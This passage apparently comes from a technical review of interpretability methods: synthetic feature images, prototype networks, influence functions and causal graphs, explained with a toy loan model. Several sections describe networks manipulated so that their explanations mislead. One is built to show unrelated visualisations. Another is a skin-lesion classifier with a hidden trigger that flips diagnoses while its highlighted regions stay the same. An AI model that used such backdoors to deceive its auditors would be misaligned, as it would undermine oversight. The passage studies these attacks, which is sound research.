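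The images from *VITAL* are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues made images for the classes of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the network assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, a leading earlier method. A separate model, not used to make the images, recognised 66.6% of the *VITAL* images and 12.9% of the MACO images. In a study with 58 people, the new images also did best on three main tasks: rating how well an image fits a class name, rating how well it matches real image patches, and describing it in words. None of those tasks required participants to predict what would happen if part of an image changed, so the negative result from 2021 still needs a direct retest with the newer methods.

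### Networks altered to show any picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be completely unrelated to a network's normal behaviour. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for noise or a synthetic image, and wired the three into a new unit A. Its behaviour amounts to

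A = max(0, F − k(1 − E)) + max(0, D − kE)

where k is a large constant. Let k be 100, F be 8 and D be 3. For a photograph, E is 1, so A = max(0, 8) + max(0, 3 − 100) = 8, the same as the feather unit. During activation maximisation E is 0, so A = max(0, 8 − 100) + max(0, 3) = 3, the same as the doughnut unit. The program follows the gradient of D and draws a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

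Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the class units of InceptionV1 in this way and could make their optimised images show anything, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that synthetic images usually cause much higher activations than photographs do. An extra unit can stay at zero for every photograph and control the optimised image only at those extreme values. Adding such units made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture, without changing the network's accuracy.

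Adding neuron h₄ from the earlier example has a similar effect on the loan network. The neuron adds 5 points for having a car but no job, a combination that no real applicant in that example has. The ideal applicant then has a car and no job, although no real applicant's score has changed.

Few networks are deliberately designed to produce misleading synthetic images, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic "cat" explains how the network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from synthetic images were about as similar to those from photographs of other classes as to those from photographs of the same class. The similarity rose only in the last third.

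Tagade and Rumbelow's images do much better on this check. Averaged over the layers of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the rank correlation with the average activations of a class was 0.54 for their images, 0.50 for individual photographs of that class and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. This answers the objection that synthetic images must produce unnatural activations. But Geirhos and colleagues had warned that an image can pass the check and still not be trustworthy, and the loan network is an example. Among applicants with a score of 3, the average hidden state is (1, 1, 0.95). The ideal applicant with a car differs from it by 0.05 in total, a typical real applicant by 0.095, and the ideal applicant without a car by 0.95. The ideal applicant with a car therefore does best on the check, even though the car is irrelevant.

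Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that better images cannot remove. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, no way of using that information guarantees smaller errors on other inputs than always guessing the midpoint of the two values. For the loan network, this means guessing 1.5 for everyone. Even knowing that the function is linear does not make reliable predictions possible if it has more than one input. The four formulas in the table above show why, since they give the same outputs at both extremes but different outputs in between. The theorem is about guarantees, so it is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' finding that synthetic images often help people in practice.

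### Using the images as hypotheses

Defenders of the method mostly accept that a synthetic image proves little. Tagade and Rumbelow point out that test-set accuracy has a similar weakness, because two models can agree on every test example and differ on a new one. They regard synthetic images as a complement to such tests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the images for exploration, but not for confirming an explanation.

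In an example from *Feature Visualization*, one optimised image suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur instead. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

Tagade and Rumbelow tried to predict the mistakes of ResNet-18, an image classifier. The image they optimised for "academic gown" included a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. Accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, but with only 50 photographs in each group the difference could be chance. The image for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much less prominent face, so they expected the network to mistake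 caps for gowns when a face was visible. Accuracy was 92.3% for caps without faces and 70.5% for caps with them, and the average probability assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25.

The second prediction is specific and would have been hard to make from overall accuracy. But photographs with faces may differ from those without in other ways, such as the size of the cap. Covering the faces in the same photographs would show how much of the difference the faces cause.

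Exploration can also miss weaker causes. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which researchers tried to help people identify trojans, which are trigger patterns planted in a network to cause wrong answers. Tagade and Rumbelow had to change their objective for their entry because maximising the logit tended to display the strong natural features of a class and hide the trigger. A feature's absence from an optimised image is therefore poor evidence that the feature has no effect.

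Recent work often uses optimised images to illustrate parts of a network that another method has already selected. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) first identifies the neurons that contribute to a prediction, then synthesises an image that maximises the sum of their activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does the same for directions found by concept classifiers, and checks the results against real examples. In both cases the image helps to name what the neurons or direction represent, but other evidence is needed to show that they affect the output.

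The ideal loan applicant has a car, a job and a home, so all three are candidate causes of the model's output. Three queries, each setting one of them to 0, show that the car has no effect and measure the effects of the other two, but only for this applicant.

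## Prototype layers and influential training examples

Some networks compute their answers from stored examples, whereas an optimised picture plays no part in a network's calculations. The best known of these networks is ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. Its main test was to tell apart 200 bird species.

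### How ProtoPNet computes its answer

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers z, at least 128 of them, which describes one area of the picture.
2. The network stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. A prototype p is a list of the same length as z. For every cell and every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² = Σ(zᵢ − pᵢ)².
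3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite at d² = 0. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity among the 49 cells.
4. The logit for a species is a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarities.

Training pulls at least one cell of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all its cells away from the prototypes of other species. It then overwrites each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so the network can display the prototype as part of a real photograph. The weight between a prototype and its own species starts at 1, and its weights for other species start at −0.5. A final step moves most of the negative weights close to 0.

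For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one prototype matched the head with a similarity of 6.499 and another matched the wing with 4.392. If both weights are 1, these matches add 10.9 to the woodpecker logit.

The formula also gives the effect of a change in distance. With ε = 0.0001 and a weight of 1, the similarity is log(2/1.0001) = 0.69 at d² = 1 and log(1.1/0.1001) = 2.40 at d² = 0.1, so reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.1 raises the logit by about 1.7. This is a causal effect because it is the difference between two interventions on d². The analyst needs no surrogate or estimate of fidelity, because the network itself uses this equation. No other method that explains by examples has such a strong claim to give causal numbers. ProtoPNet also lost little accuracy, at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the ordinary networks it was built on.

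The similarity curve is very steep near a squared distance of zero. With this ε, the woodpecker's head lies at a squared distance of about 0.0014 from its prototype. Adding 0.01 to that distance would lower the score by 2 points, whereas adding 0.01 to a squared distance of 1 would lower it by 0.005. Small changes in the activations can therefore disturb the best matches most, and these are the matches the explanation displays most prominently.

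A contribution of 6.499 also doesn't mean that covering the head would lower the logit by 6.499. The network keeps only the best match for each prototype, so if another cell matches the same prototype with a similarity of 6, the network uses that cell instead and the logit falls by only about 0.5. Covering the head can change the other prototypes' similarities too.

The full sum also has many terms, and a shorter version can be much less faithful to the network. Parise and Mac Namee (2025) induced rules from the prototype activations of a ten-species network in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, but the rules matched the network's predictions on only 70.37% of test images.

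### From the input to the distance

The weighted sum accounts exactly for how the distances produce the logit, but the distances come from an ordinary convolutional network, whose computation graph is as hard to interpret as any other network's.

A variant of the loan network shows how much this leaves open. Suppose two lenders each store one prototype, a past applicant with a car, a job and a home, and score applicants by their similarity to it. The first lender's model uses all three hidden activations to compute the distance to the prototype: h₁ (job and home), h₂ (job) and h₃ (car). The second uses only h₁ and h₂.

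| New applicant | Score with h₁, h₂ and h₃ | Score with h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Car, job and home | 9.21 | 9.21 |
| Job and home | 0.69 | 9.21 |
| Car and home | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Car and job | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Both lenders would tell an applicant with all three, "You resemble this past applicant, with a similarity of 9.21." But losing the car would take 8.52 points from this applicant with the first lender and none with the second. Although the prototype and the similarity are correct in both cases, neither shows which inputs produced the match.

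*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta et al., 2020) tries to supply the missing step by changing one visual property of an image at a time, such as hue, texture or contrast, and measuring how much its similarity to the prototype changes. The network already provides exact effects for everything after the distance, and this method adds interventions on the input. The result depends on which properties the analyst thinks of changing.

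Two image patches that the network represents with similar numbers may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* with two experiments on ProtoPNet. In the first, they took correctly classified photographs and added noise computed to make a prototype of, say, a bird's head match the bird's stomach instead. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 levels, too little for a person to notice. They moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs with one version of the network and 93% with another.

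Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. The experiment is a worst case, because people don't normally add such noise to photographs. It mainly shows that a match that looks sensible can depend on details people cannot see.

The second experiment is closer to everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but 45% to 50% on the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. So compression was a major cause of the networks' answers, yet the explanations showed heads and wings. A viewer can't tell from a picture of a compressed wing whether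 the wing or the compression produced the match. Compressing random training photographs of all species largely removed the difference in accuracy, but this fix requires someone to suspect compression first.

### Testing the highlighted patch

ProtoPNet marks each match with a box on the image. It stretches the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. Each grid cell collects information from an area much wider than the box, so the match can depend on pixels outside it, contrary to what a viewer would naturally assume. The area that can affect a cell is called its receptive field. Among the architectures in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), the smallest average receptive field was about 70% of the image.

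Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much prototype matches depend on pixels outside the highlighted region in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they found the prototype with the strongest match, drew a box around the top 10% of pixels, and changed only the pixels outside the box to weaken the match as much as possible. If only the pixels inside the box mattered, the match would stay the same. For ProtoPNet, it weakened by 23.7% on average, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

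These changes were deliberately harmful too, but better training can prevent much of the damage. Sacha and colleagues masked random parts of the training photographs and penalised the network if hiding everything outside the box changed its similarity scores. The same attack then weakened the match by only 1.7%, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%.

The problem is at least as serious in vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many newer prototype models. Their attention layers pass information between all patches. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested several such models by passing each highlighted region through the network with no other patches present. They also removed parts from the images and compared the actual effects with the contributions the models' explanations assigned to those parts. The table shows their results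 for birds. The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the contributions rank the parts in the same order as the actual effects.

| Model | Accuracy with the whole image | Accuracy with isolated regions | Accuracy with isolated regions after retraining | Correlation of claimed and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
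| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 |

The fall in the third column somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an isolated patch is an unfamiliar input for a network trained on whole pictures. Retraining weakens this objection, and PDiscoFormer recovers almost completely. The last column is stronger evidence that, in these models, the contribution an explanation assigns to a part poorly predicts what happens when the part is removed. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with the image's average colour, ProtoPNet still assigned it 83.7% of the original evidence, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere.

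Their own model, IsoPartFormer, avoids this by design. It divides a bird into six parts, processes each part separately, and allows parts to exchange information only in pairs. The logit is an exact sum of one term per part and one term per pair. The rank correlation between claimed and actual effects rises to 0.94, and accuracy is 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention. This is good evidence that a prototype network can represent the causal effects of regions faithfully without losing much accuracy. However, a rank correlation measures the order of the effects, not their size, and the sum doesn't show which features of a wing, such as its colour or stripes, produced the wing's term.

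Tests like these remain rare in medical imaging. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of the field by Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), analysed 101 papers in depth. Only 26 offered explanations based on parts or cases, and four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

### What people learn from the prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, asked crowd workers to judge six prototype networks trained on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. In one experiment, the workers saw prototypes next to the image regions the networks matched with them, and decided whether the two showed similar things. They accepted about 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43% of the best network's.

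In another experiment, workers guessed the network's answer for an image after seeing its ten strongest prototypes, each with its relative strength and class number. For ProtoPNet, they guessed correctly 96% of the time.

These results are compatible because a worker can predict the answer by checking which class number appears most often and with the highest strengths, without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues had also kept only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool, a variant whose prototypes can belong to several classes, that was true of only 12% of decisions about birds, and workers predicted its answers correctly only 49% of the time. The 96% is good evidence that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but not that they know what a prototype responds to. To predict the effect of a change to the image,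 they would need the pictures to be informative.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further in separating the prototype pictures from the network's calculation. They trained ProtoViT to recognise birds, then replaced each prototype's internal numbers with the closest match from patches of car photographs. After some further training, the network recognised birds with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes, but its explanations matched a bird's eye with a car's headlight. For the smallest of the three networks they tried, accuracy fell further, from 84.5% to 77.8%.

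This result occurs because the network computes with the prototypes' numerical values, and Baniecki and Biecek chose car patches with nearly the same values as the original prototypes. The picture is a label that someone attaches to those values, much like the name of a neuron, so high accuracy is not evidence that the label is right.

They also hid a trigger in PIP-Net, a related network they had trained to distinguish benign from malignant skin lesions. In the most successful version, a small pattern in a corner of the image reversed the diagnosis in 91% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed (87.6% before the attack and 87.5% after). One variant trained the network to highlight almost the same regions with the trigger as without it. PIP-Net's class scores are a weighted sum of its prototype activations, so the trigger must change those activations to reverse the diagnosis.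 An auditor who compared the activations for the same image with and without the pattern could find the change, but a doctor who looked only at the highlighted regions probably would not. Both attacks require access to the network's weights or training, so they don't show how often ordinary prototypes mislead.

### The effect of removing a training example

A training example can also affect an output without appearing in the finished network, because it helped to set the weights. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a prediction would change if one example had been missing from the training data. Deleting the example, retraining and comparing the predictions would answer this directly, but it takes a new training run for every example. They instead estimated the change by adapting influence functions, a technique from statistics.

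Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses cancel out. Removing an example z upsets this balance by its share, (1/n)∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. How far the weights then move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a table of second derivatives called the Hessian, H, describes:

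θ_new − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the prediction f for the present input x gives

change in f(x) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The estimated change in the prediction is the shift in the weights from removing the training example z, multiplied by the prediction's sensitivity to the weights.

Suppose a lender predicts the same score, w, for everyone with a job and a home, and chooses w to minimise the average of ½(w − y)² over ten past records, where y is the recorded score. Nine records have y = 3, and a clerk mistyped the tenth as 13. Training gives the average, w = 4. The gradient for the mistyped record is 4 − 13 = −9, and both H and the gradient of the prediction are 1, so the formula estimates that removing the record would change the score by −9/10 = −0.9. Retraining on the other nine gives w = 3, a change of −1. The estimate is slightly too small because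 it extrapolates from the slope at w = 4, but with thousands of records the difference would be negligible.

This is a quantitative causal answer, and it could be very useful to an applicant who wants the lender to correct its data. But the calculation holds the applicant's own inputs fixed, so it can't show how much the score would change if the applicant lost the job, or which neurons the change would pass through.

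### Comparing the estimates with retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it. Both assumptions hold for simple models such as logistic regression, where Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. For a small convolutional network, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, whether training penalised large weights, and which prediction was examined.

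In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined why influence estimates can differ from the results of retraining without an example. A network retrained from scratch can settle on quite different weights, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. Practical estimates also add a term that keeps the weights from moving far. Bae and colleagues showed that the estimates are often a good approximation to a different experiment, adjusting the finished network to fit the example less well while keeping its weights and other predictions close to what they were.

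Both experiments are interventions, but they can give different results. The adjustment experiment may be enough for finding mislabelled records, but testing the claim "without this record, the lender would have accepted you" requires retraining. That claim is hard to check because the effect of one record among millions can be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights. The analyst would have to average over many runs or fix all the random choices.

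Researchers have since applied such estimates to language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated the Hessian, which made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Chang and colleagues searched more than 160 billion tokens of training text for passages that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. Their gradient-based method was better than a conventional keyword search at finding passages that would raise the model's probability of the right answer if it trained on them for one more step. The keyword search was better at finding passages that state a given fact, which suggests that a passage that supports an answer does not necessarily cause it.

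*MAGIC: Near-Optimal Data Attribution for Deep Learning* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) obtained much more accurate estimates by differentiating through the training run, which avoids assuming that training ended at a minimum. The calculation has to work back through the whole run for each prediction it explains, which takes a lot of computation for a large pretrained model.

Even perfect influence estimates for single examples would miss the joint effect of a group. If a thousand documents state the same fact, deleting any one may leave the model's answer unchanged, although deleting all of them would change it. The answer is overdetermined, so an accurate estimate of each document's influence can be near zero.

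### Which change does an example describe?

Each kind of example gives the result of a different change, or of no single change at all. For a loan applicant with a car, a job and a home, the possibilities are:

| Example | What changes | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal applicant found by optimisation | All inputs together | Which combination gets the highest score |
| A stored prototype | The distance to the prototype | How much a closer match would raise the score, but not which inputs would bring it closer |
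| An influential training record | The training data | How the score would change without that record, with the applicant's inputs fixed |
| The same applicant without a job | One input | How much the job adds to this score |

The last row needs no special architecture and no calculus, only a second run of the network.

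## Building a causal graph of a network

A second run of the network shows that a job adds 3 points for a homeowner, but not which neurons produce those points. A causal graph can show both the size of the effect and the neurons that produce it. To build one, an analyst has to choose the variables, decide which arrows join them, measure the effect along each arrow, and test the graph by intervening on the network.

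None of the three families of methods alone supplies the variables, arrows and effect sizes that a quantitative causal graph needs. Rules extracted layer by layer contain variables and arrows, but reducing weights to "and" and "or" discards the effect sizes. Labelling a neuron names a variable but doesn't show how it connects to others. An optimised picture or a typical photograph is only a set of input values. ProtoPNet comes closest because it gives the exact effects of its prototype distances on its logits, but it has no readable variables between the pixels and those distances.

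### The graph of the loan network

```
job  (x₂) ──→ h₂ ── ×1 ──→ score
job  (x₂) ──→ h₁ ── ×2 ──→ score
home (x₃) ──→ h₁ ── ×2 ──→ score
car  (x₁) ──→ h₃ ── ×0 ──→ score
```

Each line is one path from an input to the score, and the number is the neuron's weight in the score. The car's path has a weight of 0, so we can delete it without changing any effect on the score. The arrow from job to h₁ needs an equation instead of a single number, because getting a job raises h₁ by 1 for a homeowner and by 0 for anyone else.

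Write (1, 1, 1) for an applicant with a car, a job and a home, whose score is 3. Losing the job lowers this score by 3. To find how much of the loss passes through each neuron, we let one neuron at a time respond to it:

- **Through h₁.** We compute h₁ as if the applicant had no job and leave h₂ alone. h₁ falls from 1 to 0 and the score from 3 to 1, a loss of 2.
- **Through h₂.** We compute h₂ as if the applicant had no job and leave h₁ alone. The score falls from 3 to 2, a loss of 1.

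The two losses add up to 3 because the score is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. The effects would not add up if we measured the decision instead, because the lender still accepts the applicant after either change alone but rejects them after both.

Researchers call this technique path patching, and it becomes slow when a network has millions of connections. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to automate the search. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it only estimates each effect:

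estimated effect = gradient of the output × difference in the activation between two runs

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection, but the estimates can be wrong where a neuron switches on. For our homeowner, the connection from job to h₁ has an effect of 2, and a gradient taken while the applicant has a job gives this correctly. Without the job, h₁ is exactly at its threshold, where software normally treats the slope as 0, so a gradient taken there gives an effect of 0.

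Both methods select arrows between parts that the engineers designed, such as whole attention layers. Most of these parts have no readable meaning, so an analyst who wants a readable graph has to get the variables from somewhere else.

### Learning the variables from the activations

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, learned the variables with autoencoders and then fitted a causal model to them. They worked with image classifiers:

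1. They inserted three or four autoencoders at different depths of the network. Each one compresses a layer's activations into a set of feature images, which are meant to show where in the photograph a concept appears. Training mainly preserves the network's final answer, and also favours feature images that are smooth and mostly empty.
2. They ran photographs through the network and switched off each feature image at random, with a probability of 0.1, recording how the later features and the answer changed.
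3. They averaged each feature image into one number and sorted the numbers into two bins.
4. They fitted a Bayesian network, which is a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. Every variable depends on all the variables in the layer before it.
5. They used the fitted graph to calculate each variable's expected effect on the classification.

The autoencoders are also meant to keep altered activations plausible. An experimenter who overwrites activations directly may create a combination that no photograph could produce. Harradon and colleagues expected to avoid this by changing the compressed code and then decoding it.

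In a version of VGG-16 trained to detect pedestrians, the strongest variable had an expected effect of 0.175 on the probability of the answer. The effect was 0.097 for a variable that seemed to represent a person's outline and 0.0007 for one that seemed to represent feet. The feet variable would look convincing in a list of labelled features, and only the interventions showed that it has little effect on the answer.

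The graph is less informative about arrows, because the order of the layers fixes them in advance. The experiment can measure their strength but cannot discover a simpler structure. Harradon and colleagues also did not report how well the fitted graph predicts the effects of new interventions, which would be the most direct test of it.

Their measure of effect is unusual too. It compares an intervention with no intervention, then averages over the values that the variable normally takes. Half the applicants to the loan network are accepted. Setting h₁ to 1 raises the acceptance rate to 100%, and setting it to 0 leaves the rate at 50%. Setting h₂ to 1 also raises it to 100%, but setting h₂ to 0 lowers it to 25%. With no other information about the applicant, the expected effects are

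h₁: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.125

h₂: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.125

The two neurons look equally important because h₂'s positive and negative effects partly cancel. Yet moving h₁ from 0 to 1 raises the acceptance rate by 50 percentage points, while the same change in h₂ raises it by 75. The difference between two stated interventions is much easier to interpret when the question is how much a neuron changes the output.

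### Cutting connections layer by layer

Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, kept the network's own neurons as variables and used interventions to decide which of them belong in the graph. Their method explains one class at a time, starting from its logit:

1. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, multiply the weights on its outgoing connections by a number β. Setting β to 0 removes the connections, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens them.
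2. Record how much the logit changes for each input from the class.
3. Use a z-test at the 5% level to check whether the average change differs from zero.
4. Keep the neurons whose removal significantly lowers the logit. If removing a neuron significantly raises the logit, treat it as a distraction.
5. Move down one layer and repeat, altering only the connections that lead to neurons already in the graph.

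With enough applicants, the method finds the right structure for the loan network. Removing a neuron's outgoing connection has the same effect on the score as setting the neuron to zero, so the graph includes h₁ and h₂ but not h₃. Cutting the connections from job or home to h₁ and h₂ lowers the average score, so the graph also includes both of these inputs but not the car.

Ahmad and colleagues applied the method to a small network for handwritten digits and to four larger classifiers of photographs. In the digit network, eight units in the second convolutional layer mattered for recognising a 3. In the larger networks, removing fewer than 20% of the top-ranked neurons for a class made accuracy on that class collapse. Removing connections that the method marked as irrelevant could improve accuracy, so the graph can also help repair a network.

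They also repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different values of β, and 98% to 100% of the neurons appeared in every run. This stability is less impressive than it sounds. The z-test uses

z = average change / (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of inputs. In the last layer, the logit depends linearly on the weights, so weakening a connection by half instead of removing it halves both the average change and the standard deviation. z stays exactly the same, and the choice of β cannot affect which neurons pass. Only the deeper layers put the method's stability to a real test.

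A neuron can also pass the z-test when its effect is small. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the logit by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 images, z is −0.1 and the neuron stays out of the graph, but with 40,000 images, the same effect gives a z of −2 and the neuron enters the graph. The test can miss a neuron with large effects, such as one that raises the logit by 1 for half the images and lowers it by 1 for the rest, because its average effect is zero. Analysts should therefore label each arrow with the average effect and its spread, not just the test result.

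The nodes of this graph are unnamed neurons. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for abstractions people can interpret, and they recommend the method for monitoring and repairing models.

### Combinations of inputs as variables

The inputs of a network usually have names. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li et al., 2021) builds a three-layer graph from them, with the inputs at the bottom, combinations of inputs in the middle, and the output at the top. A combination contributes to the output only when all its inputs are present. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and deleting any one of them removes this contribution.

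To measure the contributions, the analyst hides some inputs by giving them replacement values. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the inputs in the set S keep their real values. The contribution of the combination S is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every set T contained in S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. For a pair of inputs, this becomes

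w(both) = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The formula gives the part of the output that appears only when the two inputs occur together. It is the same subtraction that produced the exact surrogate formula for the loan network, applied here to one applicant's inputs.

Ren and colleagues prove that adding up the contributions of all the combinations present reproduces the network's output for all 2ⁿ ways of hiding n inputs. This result is limited because, with 2ⁿ contributions to match 2ⁿ outputs, the same proof works for any function, including a table of random numbers. More interestingly, they found in experiments that between 10 and 100 combinations were enough to approximate the outputs of most networks, and that the rest contributed almost nothing.

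They also tested the method on networks they had trained to reproduce formulas with known combinations of inputs. The overlap between the strongest combinations found and the true ones was 0.97 to 0.98, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for an older measure of interaction based on Shapley values. The graph can therefore accurately show which inputs act together. But it contains no neurons, so the loan network and the one-neuron network with the same scores have the same graph.

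### How the replacement value changes the graph

The contributions depend on what the analyst puts in place of a hidden input. The table shows the calculation for (1, 1, 1) with two replacement values, 0 and 0.5. The car makes no difference in either case.

| Inputs that keep their value | Score, others set to 0 | Contribution | Score, others set to 0.5 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
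| Job | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Job and home | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With a replacement value of 0, the job contributes 1 point alone, the home contributes nothing alone, and their combination adds 2 points. With 0.5, the job contributes 1.5 points, the home contributes 1, and their combination adds nothing. Each set of contributions adds up to 3 and reproduces every score in its half of the table.

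The two graphs differ because they correspond to different questions. Setting the job input to 0 represents an applicant without a job, but no applicant has a value of 0.5. For any replacement value r from 0 to 0.5, the joint contribution of job and home is 2 − 4r points, so the analyst can vary it between 0 and 2 points without changing the network.

Ren and colleagues call the best choice of replacement value an open problem. In their experiments, they started from each input's average and adjusted it slightly to make the graph simpler. For the loan network, the average is 0.5 and their limits would allow values between 0.45 and 0.55, so the joint contribution could never exceed 0.2. Simplicity is a poor goal here if it hides the fact that a home has no effect on the output without a job. For yes-or-no inputs, the other real value is usually the right replacement. A pixel or a word has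 no such obvious alternative, so it's safer to build the graph with several replacement values and report which contributions persist across them.

Each case also needs its own graph. For an applicant with a job and no home, replacing the home input with 0 changes nothing, so the graph contains only the job's 1 point and does not show that a home would add 2. The number of runs also doubles with each additional input, and Ren and colleagues concede that the method is far from computationally efficient.

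### Testing a hypothesis by swapping activations

Causal abstraction starts from a readable graph and looks for it inside the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe three steps:

1. Write down a small causal model that might explain how the network works.
2. Align each of its variables with a neuron or group of neurons.
3. Swap activations between runs, and check that the network's output changes as the model predicts.

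Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y to get an intermediate sum S, then adds z. We can treat this hypothesis as a small model of the network. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the small model on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 9, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. To test whether some group of neurons holds S, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite those neurons with their activations from (4, 5, 6). If they hold S, the output should also be 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Like resampling, it uses only activations from real runs but can combine them in ways that never occur in a real run.

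For the loan network, we hypothesize that a variable B records whether the applicant has both a job and a home, and that the score is 2B, plus 1 if the applicant has a job. We align B with h₁. The applicant (1, 1, 0), who has a car and a job but no home, scores 1. If we replace B with its value for (1, 1, 1), the small model predicts a score of 2 + 1 = 3. In the network, replacing h₁ in the run on (1, 1, 0) with its value from the run on (1, 1, 1) raises the score from 1 to 3, as predicted.

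One correct prediction is weak evidence for a hypothesis, because a wrong hypothesis can make the same prediction. If h₁ meant "owns a home", and the score were 1 for a job plus 2 for a home, the predicted score after the same swap would also be 3. To tell the two hypotheses apart, we copy h₁ from an unemployed homeowner, (0, 0, 1), into (1, 1, 0). The "owns a home" model predicts 3 again, but h₁ is 0 for that applicant, so the network's score stays at 1. Over all 16 ways to pair the four combinations of job and home, "job and home" predicts every result correctly and "owns a home" predicts 12. An explainer from Stanford AI Lab calls this share the interchange intervention accuracy, and notes that a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on it.

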